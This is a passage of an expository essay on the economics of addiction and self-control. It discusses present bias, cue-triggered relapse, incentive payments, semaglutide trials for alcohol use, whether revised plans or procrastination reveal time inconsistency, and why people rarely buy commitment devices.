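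Gruber and Köszegi's own test avoids that difficulty. They used American birth certificates, which record how much the mother smoked, and found that mothers smoked less after a legislature had passed a cigarette tax but before it took effect. Women who have just given birth aren't typical smokers and the estimate is imprecise, but we wouldn't expect this result from people who never think ahead.

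### Present bias

A person can look ahead and still fail to keep a plan. Gruber and Köszegi added quasi-hyperbolic discounting to Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction and found that present-biased smokers, like the time-consistent smokers in the original model, cut down when they expect a price rise. Their data couldn't separate the two kinds of smoker.

The two can nevertheless lead very different lives. Take the woman with a habit again, but raise her discount factor to 0.9, so that without present bias she would quit at once. Now give her a mild present bias, with β at 0.9. Her options look like this:

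| Plan | Value to her this year |
|---|---|
| Quit now | 84.0 |
| Smoke this year and quit next year | 84.3 |
| Never quit | 81.9 |

She decides to quit next year. If she is naive, she makes the same decision again every year, and so ends up with the plan she ranked last. Becker and Murphy's smoker also keeps smoking, but only because she thinks it is the best she can do.

Young smokers' forecasts suggest that many are naive. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey in which 56% of high-school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of them had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who had expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who had expected to continue. Adult smokers tried to quit about once every eight and a half months, and more than half of serious attempts failed within a week. People seem unlikely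 to need so many attempts to learn how hard quitting is, although Becker and Murphy can explain the attempts as experiments of this kind.

Gruber and Köszegi also distinguish measures that make abstaining less unpleasant, such as nicotine gum, from measures that make smoking less pleasant. A consistent planner may buy gum, but she has no reason to make smoking less pleasant if she isn't going to smoke. In one study they cite, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. The smoker's lack of ashtrays is also a measure of the second kind, because it makes smoking less pleasant.

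The two theories differ most in their implications for policy. If smokers are consistent planners, the government should tax cigarettes only for the harm smoking does to other people. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that a pack costs the smoker $30.45 in lost life expectancy. With β at 0.9 per month, the right tax is less than a tenth of that cost (about $3), because sophisticated smokers already hold back a little to influence their later selves. One set of assumptions that fits Gruber and Köszegi's data gives $1.70 a pack, and they regard $1 as a safe minimum.

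These figures assume that the smoker's long-run preferences, the ones without β, are those that count, which favours her New Year self over her evening self. However, Gruber and Köszegi show that a small tax would benefit both selves if the government returns the revenue. The evening self loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less tonight, and she gains because her later selves will smoke less too. So a friend or a government that can't decide between the two selves may still be able to offer something both would accept, though the larger taxes need further justification.

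### Hot and cold

Gruber and Köszegi's smoker still gets what she wants most at the moment she lights up. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) deny that this is always true. They start from three premises: addicts' drug use is often a mistake, past use makes people sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and addicts know this and try to manage it.

In their model, a person is normally in a "cold" mode and chooses sensibly, taking future risks into account. She decides, for example, whether to go out, stay in or enter rehabilitation. Some of these choices make her more likely to encounter a cue, such as the smell of smoke, which may put her in a "hot" mode where she uses the drug regardless of her preferences. The more she has used it in the past, the more easily a cue triggers the hot mode.

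Suppose the smoker has a 30% chance of entering the hot mode at a bar and a 5% chance at home. If she goes to the bar and smokes, we can infer what she wants from her decision to go but not from her smoking. By going, she accepted an extra 25 percentage points of risk for the sake of the evening. An observer should therefore study how she arranges her life. Bernheim and Rangel judged welfare in the same way, disregarding choices made in the hot mode, and proposed a more general criterion in 2009.

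It is hard to know which mode she was in. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, accept that drug use is sometimes rational and sometimes a cue-triggered mistake, so an observer can't tell which it was just from knowing that she is an addict. If a hot mode can last through her whole trip to the shop, it begins to look like a change of mind. Ainslie, in *Picoeconomics of Addiction* (2018), complains that such theories imagine a steady, rational self that a primitive process occasionally attacks. The 2004 model also does little to explain why many addicts recover without treatment. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* tries to explain this by letting the expected consequences of drug use strengthen a person's control.

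### Wanting and liking

The best evidence for something like a hot mode comes from the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson. Researchers had long assumed that the brain's mesolimbic dopamine system, which addictive drugs act on, produces pleasure. Berridge and Robinson tested this in the 1980s by injecting rats with a toxin that destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant areas. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if the experimenters hadn't fed them by tube. But they still licked their lips, as healthy rats do, when sugar water was put in their mouths. They apparently still liked sugar but no longer wanted it.

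Cindy Wyvell and Berridge later produced the opposite result. Their rats had learned to press a lever for sugar and had separately learned that a cue meant sugar was coming. After an injection of amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, which releases dopamine there, the cue made them press far more than usual, but they showed no sign of enjoying the taste of sugar more. The extra pressing came mostly while the cue was present, as Bernheim and Rangel's model requires.

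According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, repeated drug use makes this system react more strongly to drug cues in susceptible people, so that they want the drug more and more even if they like it less. The change lasts long after they stop using the drug.

This shows that a person can pursue something without expecting to enjoy it much. She isn't necessarily making a mistake, because people often prefer things for reasons other than pleasure, as when someone sits up all night with a dying relative. To conclude from the rat experiments that smoking the cigarette is a mistake, we also need to assume that the smoker has no other reason to smoke, or that she rejects the wanting when she thinks about it. Her regret is some evidence of the second, but we couldn't establish either from a brain recording alone.

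### Paying people to abstain

The psychologist Gene Heyman argued in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) that addicts respond to incentives much as other people do. He pointed to large surveys in which most people who had been dependent on illegal drugs had stopped by their thirties, usually without treatment. Many gave ordinary reasons, such as money or the respect of their families. If a cue removed the ability to choose, money should make little difference once the cue had appeared.

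Contingency management tests the idea directly by rewarding people for proven abstinence. In 1994 Stephen Higgins and colleagues gave 40 cocaine-dependent patients the same counselling, and offered half of them vouchers for clean urine samples during the first twelve weeks. In the voucher group, 75% completed the 24-week treatment and the longest spell of abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks, compared with 40% and 6 weeks in the other group. In 2006 Michael Prendergast and colleagues combined 47 such comparisons and found a moderate average effect of 0.42 standard deviations.

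Money helps smokers as well. Kevin Volpp and colleagues (2009) offered employees of a large American company up to $750 to complete a programme, quit and stay off cigarettes. Nine to twelve months later, 14.7% of them had quit, compared with 5% of employees who got only information about programmes. Six months later, after the payments had stopped, the figures were 9.4% and 3.6%.

Smoking and taking cocaine respond to payment, unlike the tremor of Parkinson's disease. But these results don't show that addicts were doing what they preferred before anyone paid them. Present bias would explain why a voucher for a few dollars succeeded where health, work and family had failed, since the voucher arrives within days and the other benefits take years. Bernheim and Rangel could add that the patients stayed away from places where they used to take drugs, a choice they could make in the cold mode.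 About 85% of the employees offered $750 didn't quit, either because they valued smoking more than the money and their health together or because the offer couldn't change whatever kept them smoking.

### Taking away the craving

Recent trials have tested drugs that act on the craving itself. Addiction researchers noticed semaglutide, a treatment for diabetes and obesity, partly because patients reported losing interest in alcohol. Christian Hendershot and colleagues tested it in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025), a trial of 48 people who were not seeking treatment. According to the review *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes*, those who took semaglutide had weaker cravings and drank less on drinking days, but their average consumption over all days, including those without alcohol, did not differ significantly from the placebo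 group's.

A larger trial followed in May 2026, with 108 people who had obesity and wanted treatment for alcohol use disorder. All were also offered cognitive behavioural therapy. *Once weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (2026) reports that over 26 weeks the share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and by 26.4 with the placebo. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 13.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 22). Craving also fell more in the semaglutide group, according to NIH's *GLP-1 plus therapy can reduce heavy drinking*. In July, AJMC (2026) covered a trial of semaglutide pills that also found fewer heavy drinking days.

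It isn't yet clear how the drug works. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, an editorial from September 2026, lists possible explanations: changes in the brain's reward system, weight loss, and aversion caused by the treatment. If the drug mainly makes people feel sick when they drink, it resembles Antabuse more than a cure for craving.

If semaglutide does reduce craving, and people drink less as a result, then craving was one cause of their drinking. Every model in this section already includes that cause. In Becker and Murphy's model, the drug lowers the value of a drink. In Gruber and Köszegi's it weakens the temptation, and in Bernheim and Rangel's it makes the hot mode rarer. The result would not show that the drinkers never really wanted to drink, just as semaglutide's effect on hunger does not show that its users never really wanted to eat.

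The decision to take the drug is better evidence of what people wanted. People in the 2026 trial had come for treatment and accepted weekly injections that might remove their desire for alcohol. Someone content with that desire would have little reason to do this, although the prospect of losing weight may have attracted some. The 2025 volunteers had not come for treatment, so their reduced drinking is weaker evidence that they had wanted to drink less.

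### A cigarette after a year

Suppose the smoker tries again, goes a whole year without a cigarette, and then smokes one.

Becker and Murphy would look for a change in her life. By now her habit should have faded. In one combination of values that Gruber and Köszegi found compatible with their data, 60% of the stock disappears every month, which leaves practically none after a year. So the cause should be new, such as a divorce or losing her job, and serious enough to justify the habit she is about to rebuild. If she expected the event, she might even start smoking before it happened. Her relapse would then reveal that smoking had become worthwhile to her, even with all its consequences.

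With present bias, a smaller upset is enough to cause a relapse. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose a bad year makes smoking worth an extra 4 units to a woman with no habit. If she has no present bias, smoking for a year and then quitting is worth 99.7 to her, and she abstains because never smoking is worth 100. With β at 0.9, smoking for a year and then quitting is worth 91.3 and never smoking is worth 91, so she smokes. She intends to stop next year, but by then she has a habit, and if she is naive she puts off quitting every year. Her relapse shows that she wanted to smoke for a while, but not that she wanted to become a smoker again. We could check this by asking her beforehand how long she expected it to last. Ainslie would add that the cigarette may make her expect further lapses.

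Bernheim and Rangel would ask where she was when she relapsed. She might have had a good week and then visited the friend on whose balcony she always used to smoke. According to *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, cues can trigger intense wanting for years after someone stops, so a year's abstinence would not protect her the way it does in Becker and Murphy's model. If the cue put her in the hot mode, the cigarette reveals nothing about her preferences, though her decision to visit the friend may.

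These causes often occur together. A woman whose marriage has just ended may well spend the evening on that balcony, and an observer who saw only that she smoked couldn't tell whether the divorce, present bias or the balcony caused it.

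## Can choices alone show a failure of self-control?

An observer who sees only that someone smoked a cigarette has little evidence of whether their self-control failed. Experimenters can gather more by asking people for a plan, waiting, and then letting them choose again. But a change of plan counts as time inconsistency only if the person learned nothing new in the meantime, and experimenters rarely know what people learned.

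### Snacks and Greek letters

In 1998 Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose a healthy or an unhealthy snack for delivery a week later, and about 50% chose the healthy one. At the end of the week, the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again, and only about 20% chose the healthy snack. In *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2021) add that far more people switched to the unhealthy snack than away from it.

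In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) used work instead of food. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks of dull tasks, copying out blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris. Everyone who finished received $100 in the last week, so people only had to decide when to work. In the first week, they divided a stock of tasks between weeks two and three at several exchange rates. At the best rate, each task they put off became half a task, and at the worst it became one and a half. In the second week, when the earlier batch was due, they divided the stock again. A lottery then picked which decision they had to carry out.

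The 80 people in the main analysis had planned an average of 26.6 tasks for the earlier date, but when the day came they cut this to 24.1. The researchers estimated β at about 0.89, where 1 means no present bias. Most of the same people also divided cash between dates, and the estimates for cash were between 0.97 and 0.99. People with a strong present bias about work were no more likely than others to have one about money.

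One explanation is that people don't have to spend money when they receive it. Someone who takes $20 today can save it, and someone who wants a treat today can borrow to buy it. A choice between payment dates may therefore reflect little more than the interest rates a person faces. Participants in the experiment, by contrast, couldn't borrow or save the Greek-letter tasks.

### Three properties of a ranking

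Most earlier experiments, like the one on pigeons, did not let subjects revise a plan. When people were less patient when choosing between two near rewards than between two distant ones, the experimenters concluded that these people would go back on their plans. Halevy (2015) showed in *Time Consistency* that this conclusion needs a further assumption.

Suppose a student can have $100 on some date or $105 a week later. Her preferences are stationary if, today, she makes the same choice whether the $100 would come now or in four weeks. They are time-invariant if, four weeks from now, she will make the same choice between $100 immediately and $105 a week later as she makes today. They are time-consistent if her choice today between $100 in week four and $105 in week five is the same as the one she will make when week four arrives.

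Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. So an experimenter who finds that preferences aren't stationary can infer that they are time-inconsistent only by assuming that they are time-invariant. In Strotz's example, a man wants champagne on his birthday, which is ten days away. He would rather have the bottle in ten days than in nine, but he wouldn't rather have it in eleven days than in ten. His preferences aren't stationary, but they are time-consistent, because he will never revise them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks time consistency has some intuitive appeal as a requirement and stationarity has none.

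Halevy tested all three properties on economics students in their weekly classes, so collecting a later payment took no extra trip. He asked how much they would want in one week instead of $100 today, and how much in five weeks instead of $100 in four weeks. Four weeks later, he asked the first question again.

| Properties that a student's answers had | Students |
|---|---|
| All three | 41 |
| Stationarity only | 25 |
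| Time consistency only | 15 |
| Time invariance only | 12 |
| None | 24 |

A student with textbook present bias would give the same answers whenever Halevy asked and always be less patient about today than about later dates. Only 3 of the 117 students did both. Of the 61 who revised their plans, 37 became less patient, which isn't significantly more than half.

Some of the revisions may have had causes other than a failure of self-control. On at least one of the two dates, 25 students took an immediate $100 over everything on offer a week later, including $110. Only 4 of them gave the same answers about immediate payments on both dates. Perhaps the others were short of cash on only one date. A student who finds that she can't pay this week's rent may revise her choice because she has learned something new. Halevy still found a substantial group whose revisions didn't seem to be explained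 by a shortage of cash or distrust of the experimenter.

Halevy also doubted the result for Greek letters. People made their plans in the laboratory but revised them online, and the lottery gave the later decisions a 90% chance of counting and the plans only 10%. He notes that when Augenblick and colleagues repeated the study without the unequal odds, the difference between plans and later decisions was significant only at high interest rates.

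### Averages across many studies

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles on experiments in which people divided a budget between two dates. Many of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from 1, which means no present bias, but the rest pointed to present bias. They also found modest signs that researchers were more likely to report present bias than its absence. The estimates differed mainly by whether the reward was money, though this difference was smaller after a correction for selective reporting.

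*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) is a larger analysis, covering 86 studies. It estimates β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (95% confidence interval 0.643 to 0.857). Present bias was stronger for work than for money, but weaker for work than for things people consume, such as food.

An earlier experiment by Cheung, Tymula and Wang does not fit this order. When people decided on the sooner date itself rather than in advance, they took 4.2% more food on that date and 7% more money. Reddinger (2025) found far greater present bias about work when the consequence of a choice was certain as well as immediate. If that is right, experiments that use a lottery to decide which of many choices is carried out may underestimate the bias.

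In *Choice reversal without temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) found that people often changed their plans and wanted to keep their options open. Neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting could account for this behaviour, but keeping options open makes sense for someone who expects to learn something before the planned day.

### What people learn in a week

Suppose a woman with no present bias chooses a snack a week ahead. On 80% of days the unhealthy snack would be better for her by 1 unit. On the other 20% she has eaten too much and craves something light, so the unhealthy snack would be worse by 5. A week ahead she doesn't know which kind of day it will be, so on average the unhealthy snack is worth

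0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2

more than the healthy one. She orders the healthy snack. When the day comes she knows how she feels, and four times out of five she switches.

Strack and Taubinsky use this example to reproduce Read and van Leeuwen's figures. Suppose 38% of people are like this woman and the other 62% already know a week ahead how they will feel. Then everyone in the first group and a fifth of the second choose the healthy snack in advance, about 50% of people in total. On the day, only 20% choose it. About 30% of people therefore switch to the unhealthy snack and none switch the other way, even though nobody has lost any self-control.

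Strack and Taubinsky (2026) proved that the problem in this example is hard to avoid. Their main result covers single-peaked preferences, in which the options lie along a line and a person likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. Preferences over how much of a job to do today are usually single-peaked, and preferences between two options always are. For such preferences, revised plans show that a person is inconsistent only if there are two options that she ranks one way in advance and the opposite way every time on the day. If she plans to do half the work this week, for example, she has to do less than half whatever happens that week, not just less on average. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this kind with such a result.

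A choice shows which option is better that day, but not by how much, so anyone who wants to defend the woman's consistency can assume that her rare bad days are as bad as the defence requires.

The same defence works for the smoker. She planned to abstain and then smoked on 27 evenings out of 30. If smoking was better than abstaining by 1 on those evenings and worse by 10 on the other three, abstaining throughout was the right plan for someone who couldn't tell the evenings apart in advance, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. This is hard to believe without knowing why smoking was so much worse on those three evenings, and why she threw out her ashtrays when she could have decided each evening. But her plan and her choices on the 30 evenings don't rule it out, and our doubts rest on what we know about smoking and the rest of her behaviour.

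How much people learn between the two decisions can be partly measured. Strack and Taubinsky point to a food experiment by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger in which the same people revised their orders on two occasions. People who switched towards unhealthy food the first time were only slightly more likely to do so the second time, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.33. Lasting differences between people therefore explain 4% to 11% of the variation in revisions. For the Greek letters and Tetris tasks, the figure is at most 2%.

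Most of the variation must come from things that change from week to week, such as hunger, a deadline elsewhere, or careless answers. But these don't necessarily cause the average shift towards unhealthy food or later work. News that pushes people equally often and equally hard in both directions would roughly cancel out. To explain the shift without present bias, the news has to push people more in the direction of the shift, as it does in the snack example.

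False expectations could have the same effect. Someone who always expects next week to be quieter than it is will keep cutting back the work she planned for it. Strack and Taubinsky count her as inconsistent too, because her plan rests on a mistake about the odds. But we can't detect this mistake from revised plans any better than we can detect present bias.

### From 0.15 to 8.17

Economists usually want a number for β, and here the assumptions about learning matter even more. Strack and Taubinsky imagine data much like those on Greek letters. A person plans to do half of a job this week and half next week. When this week comes she does 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If the cost of work rises with the square of the amount, the share x that she does this week satisfies

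x / (1 − x) = β × (expected difficulty next week / expected difficulty this week)

When she makes the plan, the same equation holds without β. She may therefore do less than she planned because β is below 1, because she has learned something about the two weeks, or both. Here are some of the values that fit the data exactly:

| What she learns between the plan and the work | β if cost rises with the square | β if cost rises with the cube |
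|---|---|---|
| How hard each week is, the two being unrelated | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Only how hard this week is | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Only how hard next week will be | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| How hard this week is, when next week tends to be more extreme in the same direction | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| How hard this week is, when about half the effect lasts until next week | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The assumed difficulty of a week is usually a little below its average and occasionally far above it. If she learns only this week's difficulty, she will usually find the week easier than she expected. A consistent person would then tend to do more than planned, so it takes a strong bias to explain why she does less. If she learns only next week's difficulty, she will usually find that next week will be easier than this one. That is a good reason to leave some work for next week, and a β of 0.93 is enough to explain the rest of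 the shortfall.

β values of 0.72, 0.82 and 0.93 are all believable, but they imply considerably different degrees of weak will in this person. A β of 8.17 is not believable, because it means caring eight times as much about next week's effort as about today's. Published estimates usually rest on the assumptions in the first row. When Strack and Taubinsky allowed for other kinds of news in the real data on Greek letters and Tetris, any β between 0.66 and 1.12 was possible, even after they excluded the most extreme 20% of the individual estimates.

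### Waiting for an easier day

Procrastination seems a more promising sign of present bias. People often finish a job just before it is due, which some researchers have treated as evidence of procrastination. O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive filmgoer does this with his report. In that example, though, we knew what each film was worth to him. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, asked what an observer can learn without knowing how much trouble the job would have been on each day.

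A person with no present bias can also have a good reason to put off a job, because it may be less trouble tomorrow. Economists call the value of this chance the option value of waiting.

Suppose a man has six days to pay a fine. Paying takes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 units of effort, depending on how busy he is that day. Each amount is equally likely, and he learns the day's amount in the morning. Missing the deadline would be far worse. If he reaches the last day, he has to pay, which takes 3.5 units on average. So on the fifth day he pays if it takes 1, 2 or 3 units, and otherwise waits. His average effort from the fifth day onwards is then 2.75 units, so on the fourth day he pays only if it takes 1 or 2. On the first day, with five more chances of an easy day, he pays only if it takes 1.

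Suppose a woman with a β of 0.8, who knows about her bias, has a similar fine to pay. Her possible costs are 2, 3, 6, 10, 12 and 15, also equally likely.

| Day | The man pays if the cost is below | The woman pays if the cost is below | Chance that each pays, if still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 | 2.79 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 3.19 | 1 in 3 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 3.78 | 1 in 3 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 4.67 | 1 in 3 |
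| 5 | 3.50 | 6.40 | 1 in 2 |
| 6 | any cost | any cost | certain |

Someone who saw only the dates of payment could never tell the man and the woman apart. With his costs, she would have put off paying more often. On the fifth day, for example, she would have waited at a cost of 3, because the next day's average cost of 3.5 would have felt like 2.8. But her own costs on bad days are so high that waiting is riskier for her than for him, which offsets her bias.

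Heidhues and Strack give a more realistic example, in which two drivers each have 30 days to pay a parking fine. One has a β of 1 and the other a β of 0.8, and the trouble of paying varies somewhat differently for each. Their chances of paying differ by less than 0.5% on any day. If they haven't paid before the last day, each has a chance of just over 73% of paying then.

If the costs come from the same distribution every day, the chance that someone does an unfinished job never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever their β. Heidhues and Strack proved that, conversely, for any pattern of completion rates that never falls and any β and δ, some distribution of costs would make a person with those values produce exactly that pattern, whether they are sophisticated or fully naive. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the exact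 chance of completion on each day. A rush before the deadline is therefore no evidence of present bias, although present bias may well cause many such rushes.

Researchers usually estimate present bias by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of costs. Heidhues and Strack simulated a person with no present bias (β = 1), who had five days to finish a job and whose payoffs followed a uniform distribution. They then estimated β using the correct average, spread and δ, but the wrong shape. Depending on the shape they assumed, the best estimate of β ranged from 0.56 to 0.82. Assuming a bell curve gave 0.82 and fitted the completion rates almost perfectly, so a researcher could not have told from the data that the person had no present bias.

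### Asking for a price

Observers do better when they can find out how much a person prefers one option to another. Suppose, in the snack experiment, a woman says a week ahead that she would give up $1 to get the healthy snack. On the day, she would give up $1 for the unhealthy one with a probability of 80%, and $5 for the healthy one with a probability of 20%. Her average price for the healthy snack on the day is

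0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20

If she were consistent and knew the odds, her price in advance would equal this average. It is 80 cents higher, and nothing she learned can explain the difference, because the prices already reflect how bad her bad days are.

This works only if the money is worth the same to her on both occasions. Strack and Taubinsky therefore suggest payments far in the future. Being hungry today doesn't change what a dollar will be worth next year, whereas immediate cash might have been worth more to some of Halevy's students in one week than in another. A chore due in a year would also work, since people are unlikely to learn anything about it in a week.

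Augenblick and Rabin used this approach to measure present bias about work. They asked people how much work they would do for various payments, all of which would arrive later. With a β of 0.9, someone who would have agreed in advance to do a job for $9 will on average want $10 when the work is due immediately.

For jobs with a deadline, Heidhues and Strack propose asking people each day what they would pay to get out of the task, for example by having someone else file their taxes. The option value of waiting shrinks quickly near the deadline, because few chances of an easy day remain, but a taste for putting things off does not shrink this way. If the man and the woman with the fines would each pay a dollar to avoid a unit of trouble, his price for getting out of the task rises from $1.87 on the first day to $3.50 on the fifth, and hers from $2.79 to $6.40.

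Even so, measuring β this way takes a lot of data. Heidhues and Strack tried it on their simulated person with a β of 1. With prices and exact completion rates for five periods, and with the correct δ, they could narrow β only to between 0.82 and 1.28. With 20 periods they could estimate it closely if they already knew δ, but if they didn't, they couldn't rule out a β of 0.84. These figures also assume that the person is sophisticated and that the costs follow the same distribution throughout. To know completion rates exactly, a researcher would need an unlimited number of identical people. Strack and Taubinsky found that adding data on who accepts a commitment device doesn't solve the problem either.

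To test the smoker, we could ask her at New Year how much of next year's pay she would give up to spend the twelfth evening without a cigarette, then ask her again on the evening itself. One evening wouldn't be enough, because she might have had bad news that afternoon. But suppose we did this for many evenings, and the amounts she named at New Year were on average well above those she named on the evenings themselves. What she learned on each day couldn't explain the gap, unless at New Year she had misjudged how likely such news was. We would also have to assume that a craving doesn't change how much she cares about next year's pay, which would be hard to check while she is having one.

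## Does paying for commitment show which desire is the real one?

Asking the smoker to name a price on dozens of evenings would take a long time. It might be quicker to find out whether she would pay to have cigarettes put out of her reach.

Someone whose ranking never changes, and who feels no temptation, would never pay to restrict her options, because an option she can ignore does her no harm and may prove useful. This is why airlines have to discount non-refundable tickets. So a person who pays extra for a restriction appears to have a conflict. She seems to expect that she will later choose something she now disapproves of, or at least that resisting it will be unpleasant, as it was for the diner with the salad.

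This works only if the restriction gives her no other benefit. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson (2015) therefore counts only "pure" restrictions as commitments, leaving out savings plans that reduce a person's taxes or keep money away from a spouse. The smoker's $300 payment doesn't count, because the programme may also have given her advice and company. Throwing out the ashtrays does count, but it cost her very little.

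### Deposits and locks

Some smokers in the Philippines could buy something closer to pure commitment. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank whose staff approached smokers in the street and offered a randomly chosen group of them an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals. A smoker could open it with 50 pesos, about $1, and add to it for six months. At the end the smoker took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity.

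Of the 781 smokers who got the offer, 83 signed. Their balances grew to about 550 pesos on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income. Six months after the contracts ended, when no deposits were at stake, the bank gave a surprise test to everyone it could find. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose pass rate was between 9% and 15%, depending on how one counts people who weren't tested.

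That effect is large, perhaps too large to have come only from the smokers who signed. Only 11% signed, so if the contract helped nobody else, it must have made about a third of them quit. But in the largest of the study's three waves, fewer than a quarter of the signers passed the later test. Giné and colleagues suggest that the offer may have encouraged some smokers who turned it down, and chance may have contributed too. Most signers also had a weekly visit from a deposit collector, and J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the visits and how much from the money.

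In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, an earlier study with the same bank, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered 710 clients a savings account that they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account. 202 clients opened one, and 167 of them also bought a money box to which only the bank had the key. After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in the control group, a difference of about 80% of their starting savings. Half of the locked accounts still held only the opening deposit.

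A third group got the same visit from the bank and the same encouragement to save, but no offer of a lock. Average savings were not significantly higher in the first group than in the third, although more people in the first group increased their savings. The lock therefore seems to have helped some people save, but its effect on average savings is uncertain.

The best sign that the buyers were in conflict with themselves comes from a survey Ashraf and colleagues carried out beforehand. Women who were impatient about money now but patient about money in six months were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account. For men the difference was small and not significant. Some of the women may instead have wanted to keep money from their families. Married women were no more likely than single women to open the account, which counts against husbands as the explanation, but most single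 women in the Philippines live with relatives and may have wanted to keep money from them.

### An expensive gym

Buying a gym membership can also look like a commitment. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Those who paid a flat fee of over $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. They gave up an average of $600 in savings over their whole membership.

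A member who knows she is lazy might pay extra for a flat fee, because each visit is then free and she is more likely to go. But a member who expects to go often would buy the same contract, since a $70 fee is cheaper than passes for anyone who goes more than seven times. Members often overestimate how much they will go. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest, who on average expected to go 11.5 times in the next four weeks. Those who got no reward for going went 7.2 times. So a member who wastes her membership may have foreseen her laziness and chosen a flat fee that didn't help enough, or she may not have foreseen it.

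### Why so few people sign

If present bias is common and people know about it, we might expect a large market for commitments. Carrera and colleagues list 33 studies in which researchers offered people commitments. When people had to risk their own money on a penalty, an average of 22% accepted. When they were risking money the researchers had given them, 47% did. In the study of Greek letters and Tetris, commitment was popular when it was free but not when it had a price. Laibson adds that very little commitment has appeared on the market without the help of behavioural economists or their students. Dean Karlan, who worked on both of the Philippine studies, co-founded stickK, which offers commitment contracts online.

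Perhaps few people have a conflict. Laibson's explanation is that people who do have one, and know it, may still be better off without a commitment. Suppose a woman has to do a job that takes about an hour. Depending on how busy she is that day, doing it costs her anything from nothing to $40, with every amount equally likely, and she learns the day's cost in the morning. Each day's delay costs her another $5, which comes later and which she therefore discounts as well. Her β is 0.7. With these figures, which are Laibson's, his model gives the following results:

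| | She does the job if it costs less than | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Without present bias | $20.00 | $15.00 |
| With present bias, free to choose the day | $14.68 | $15.97 |
| With present bias and a deadline on the first day | any amount | $20.00 |

Her bias makes her wait too often, but this costs her only about a dollar. A deadline would stop her from waiting but cost her four dollars, because the first day might be terrible. A better contract would excuse her on busy days, but nobody else can tell which days those are. She would therefore turn the deadline down even if it were free and she foresaw her own behaviour perfectly.

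A deadline becomes more attractive if the job costs about the same every day. Even then, if she believes that her β is 0.85, she would pay less than $3.53 for one, and Laibson roughly guesses that a contract costs $5 to set up, including the trouble. He calls commitment "a hothouse flower". His example is a single chore, and a smoker has more at stake. But it shows that we can't take a refusal to commit as evidence that someone has no conflict.

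People may also live under restrictions they never sought. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, describes people who choose an organisation because its members have done well. If it has strict rules, they are bound by them, whether or not they knew they needed such rules.

### Half-seen lapses

Few people would pay much to prevent lapses they don't expect. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) found that their 100 participants chose to do 10% to 12% fewer dull transcription tasks when they had to do the work immediately, which implies a β of about 0.83. The participants also predicted their own later choices. From these predictions, Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants understood only 9% to 18% of their present bias, as if they believed their β was about 0.97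 or 0.98.

Other groups seem to know themselves better. Carrera and colleagues estimate that their gym members had a β of 0.55 but believed it to be 0.84, so they foresaw about a third of their present bias. They cite a study of people trying to quit smoking, in which the actual β was 0.67 and the believed β was 0.85. They also cite a study of payday borrowers, who foresaw nearly all of their bias, with an actual β of 0.74 and a believed β of 0.77.

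A person who foresees part of her self-control problem may be worse off than one who foresees none of it. Suppose abstaining tonight causes the smoker a discomfort of 9 and brings a benefit of 10 later. If her β is 0.7, the benefit will feel like 7 tonight and she will smoke. If she thinks her β is 0.85, she expects the benefit to feel like 8.5, so she thinks a small penalty for smoking will be enough to make her abstain. She signs a contract with a penalty of 1, expecting the benefit and the avoided penalty to feel like 9.35 together. When the evening comes, they feel like 7.7, so she smokes and pays the penalty as well. A penalty of 3 would have been enough to make her abstain. If she had been fully naive, she would have smoked but had no penalty to pay, because she wouldn't have signed a contract.

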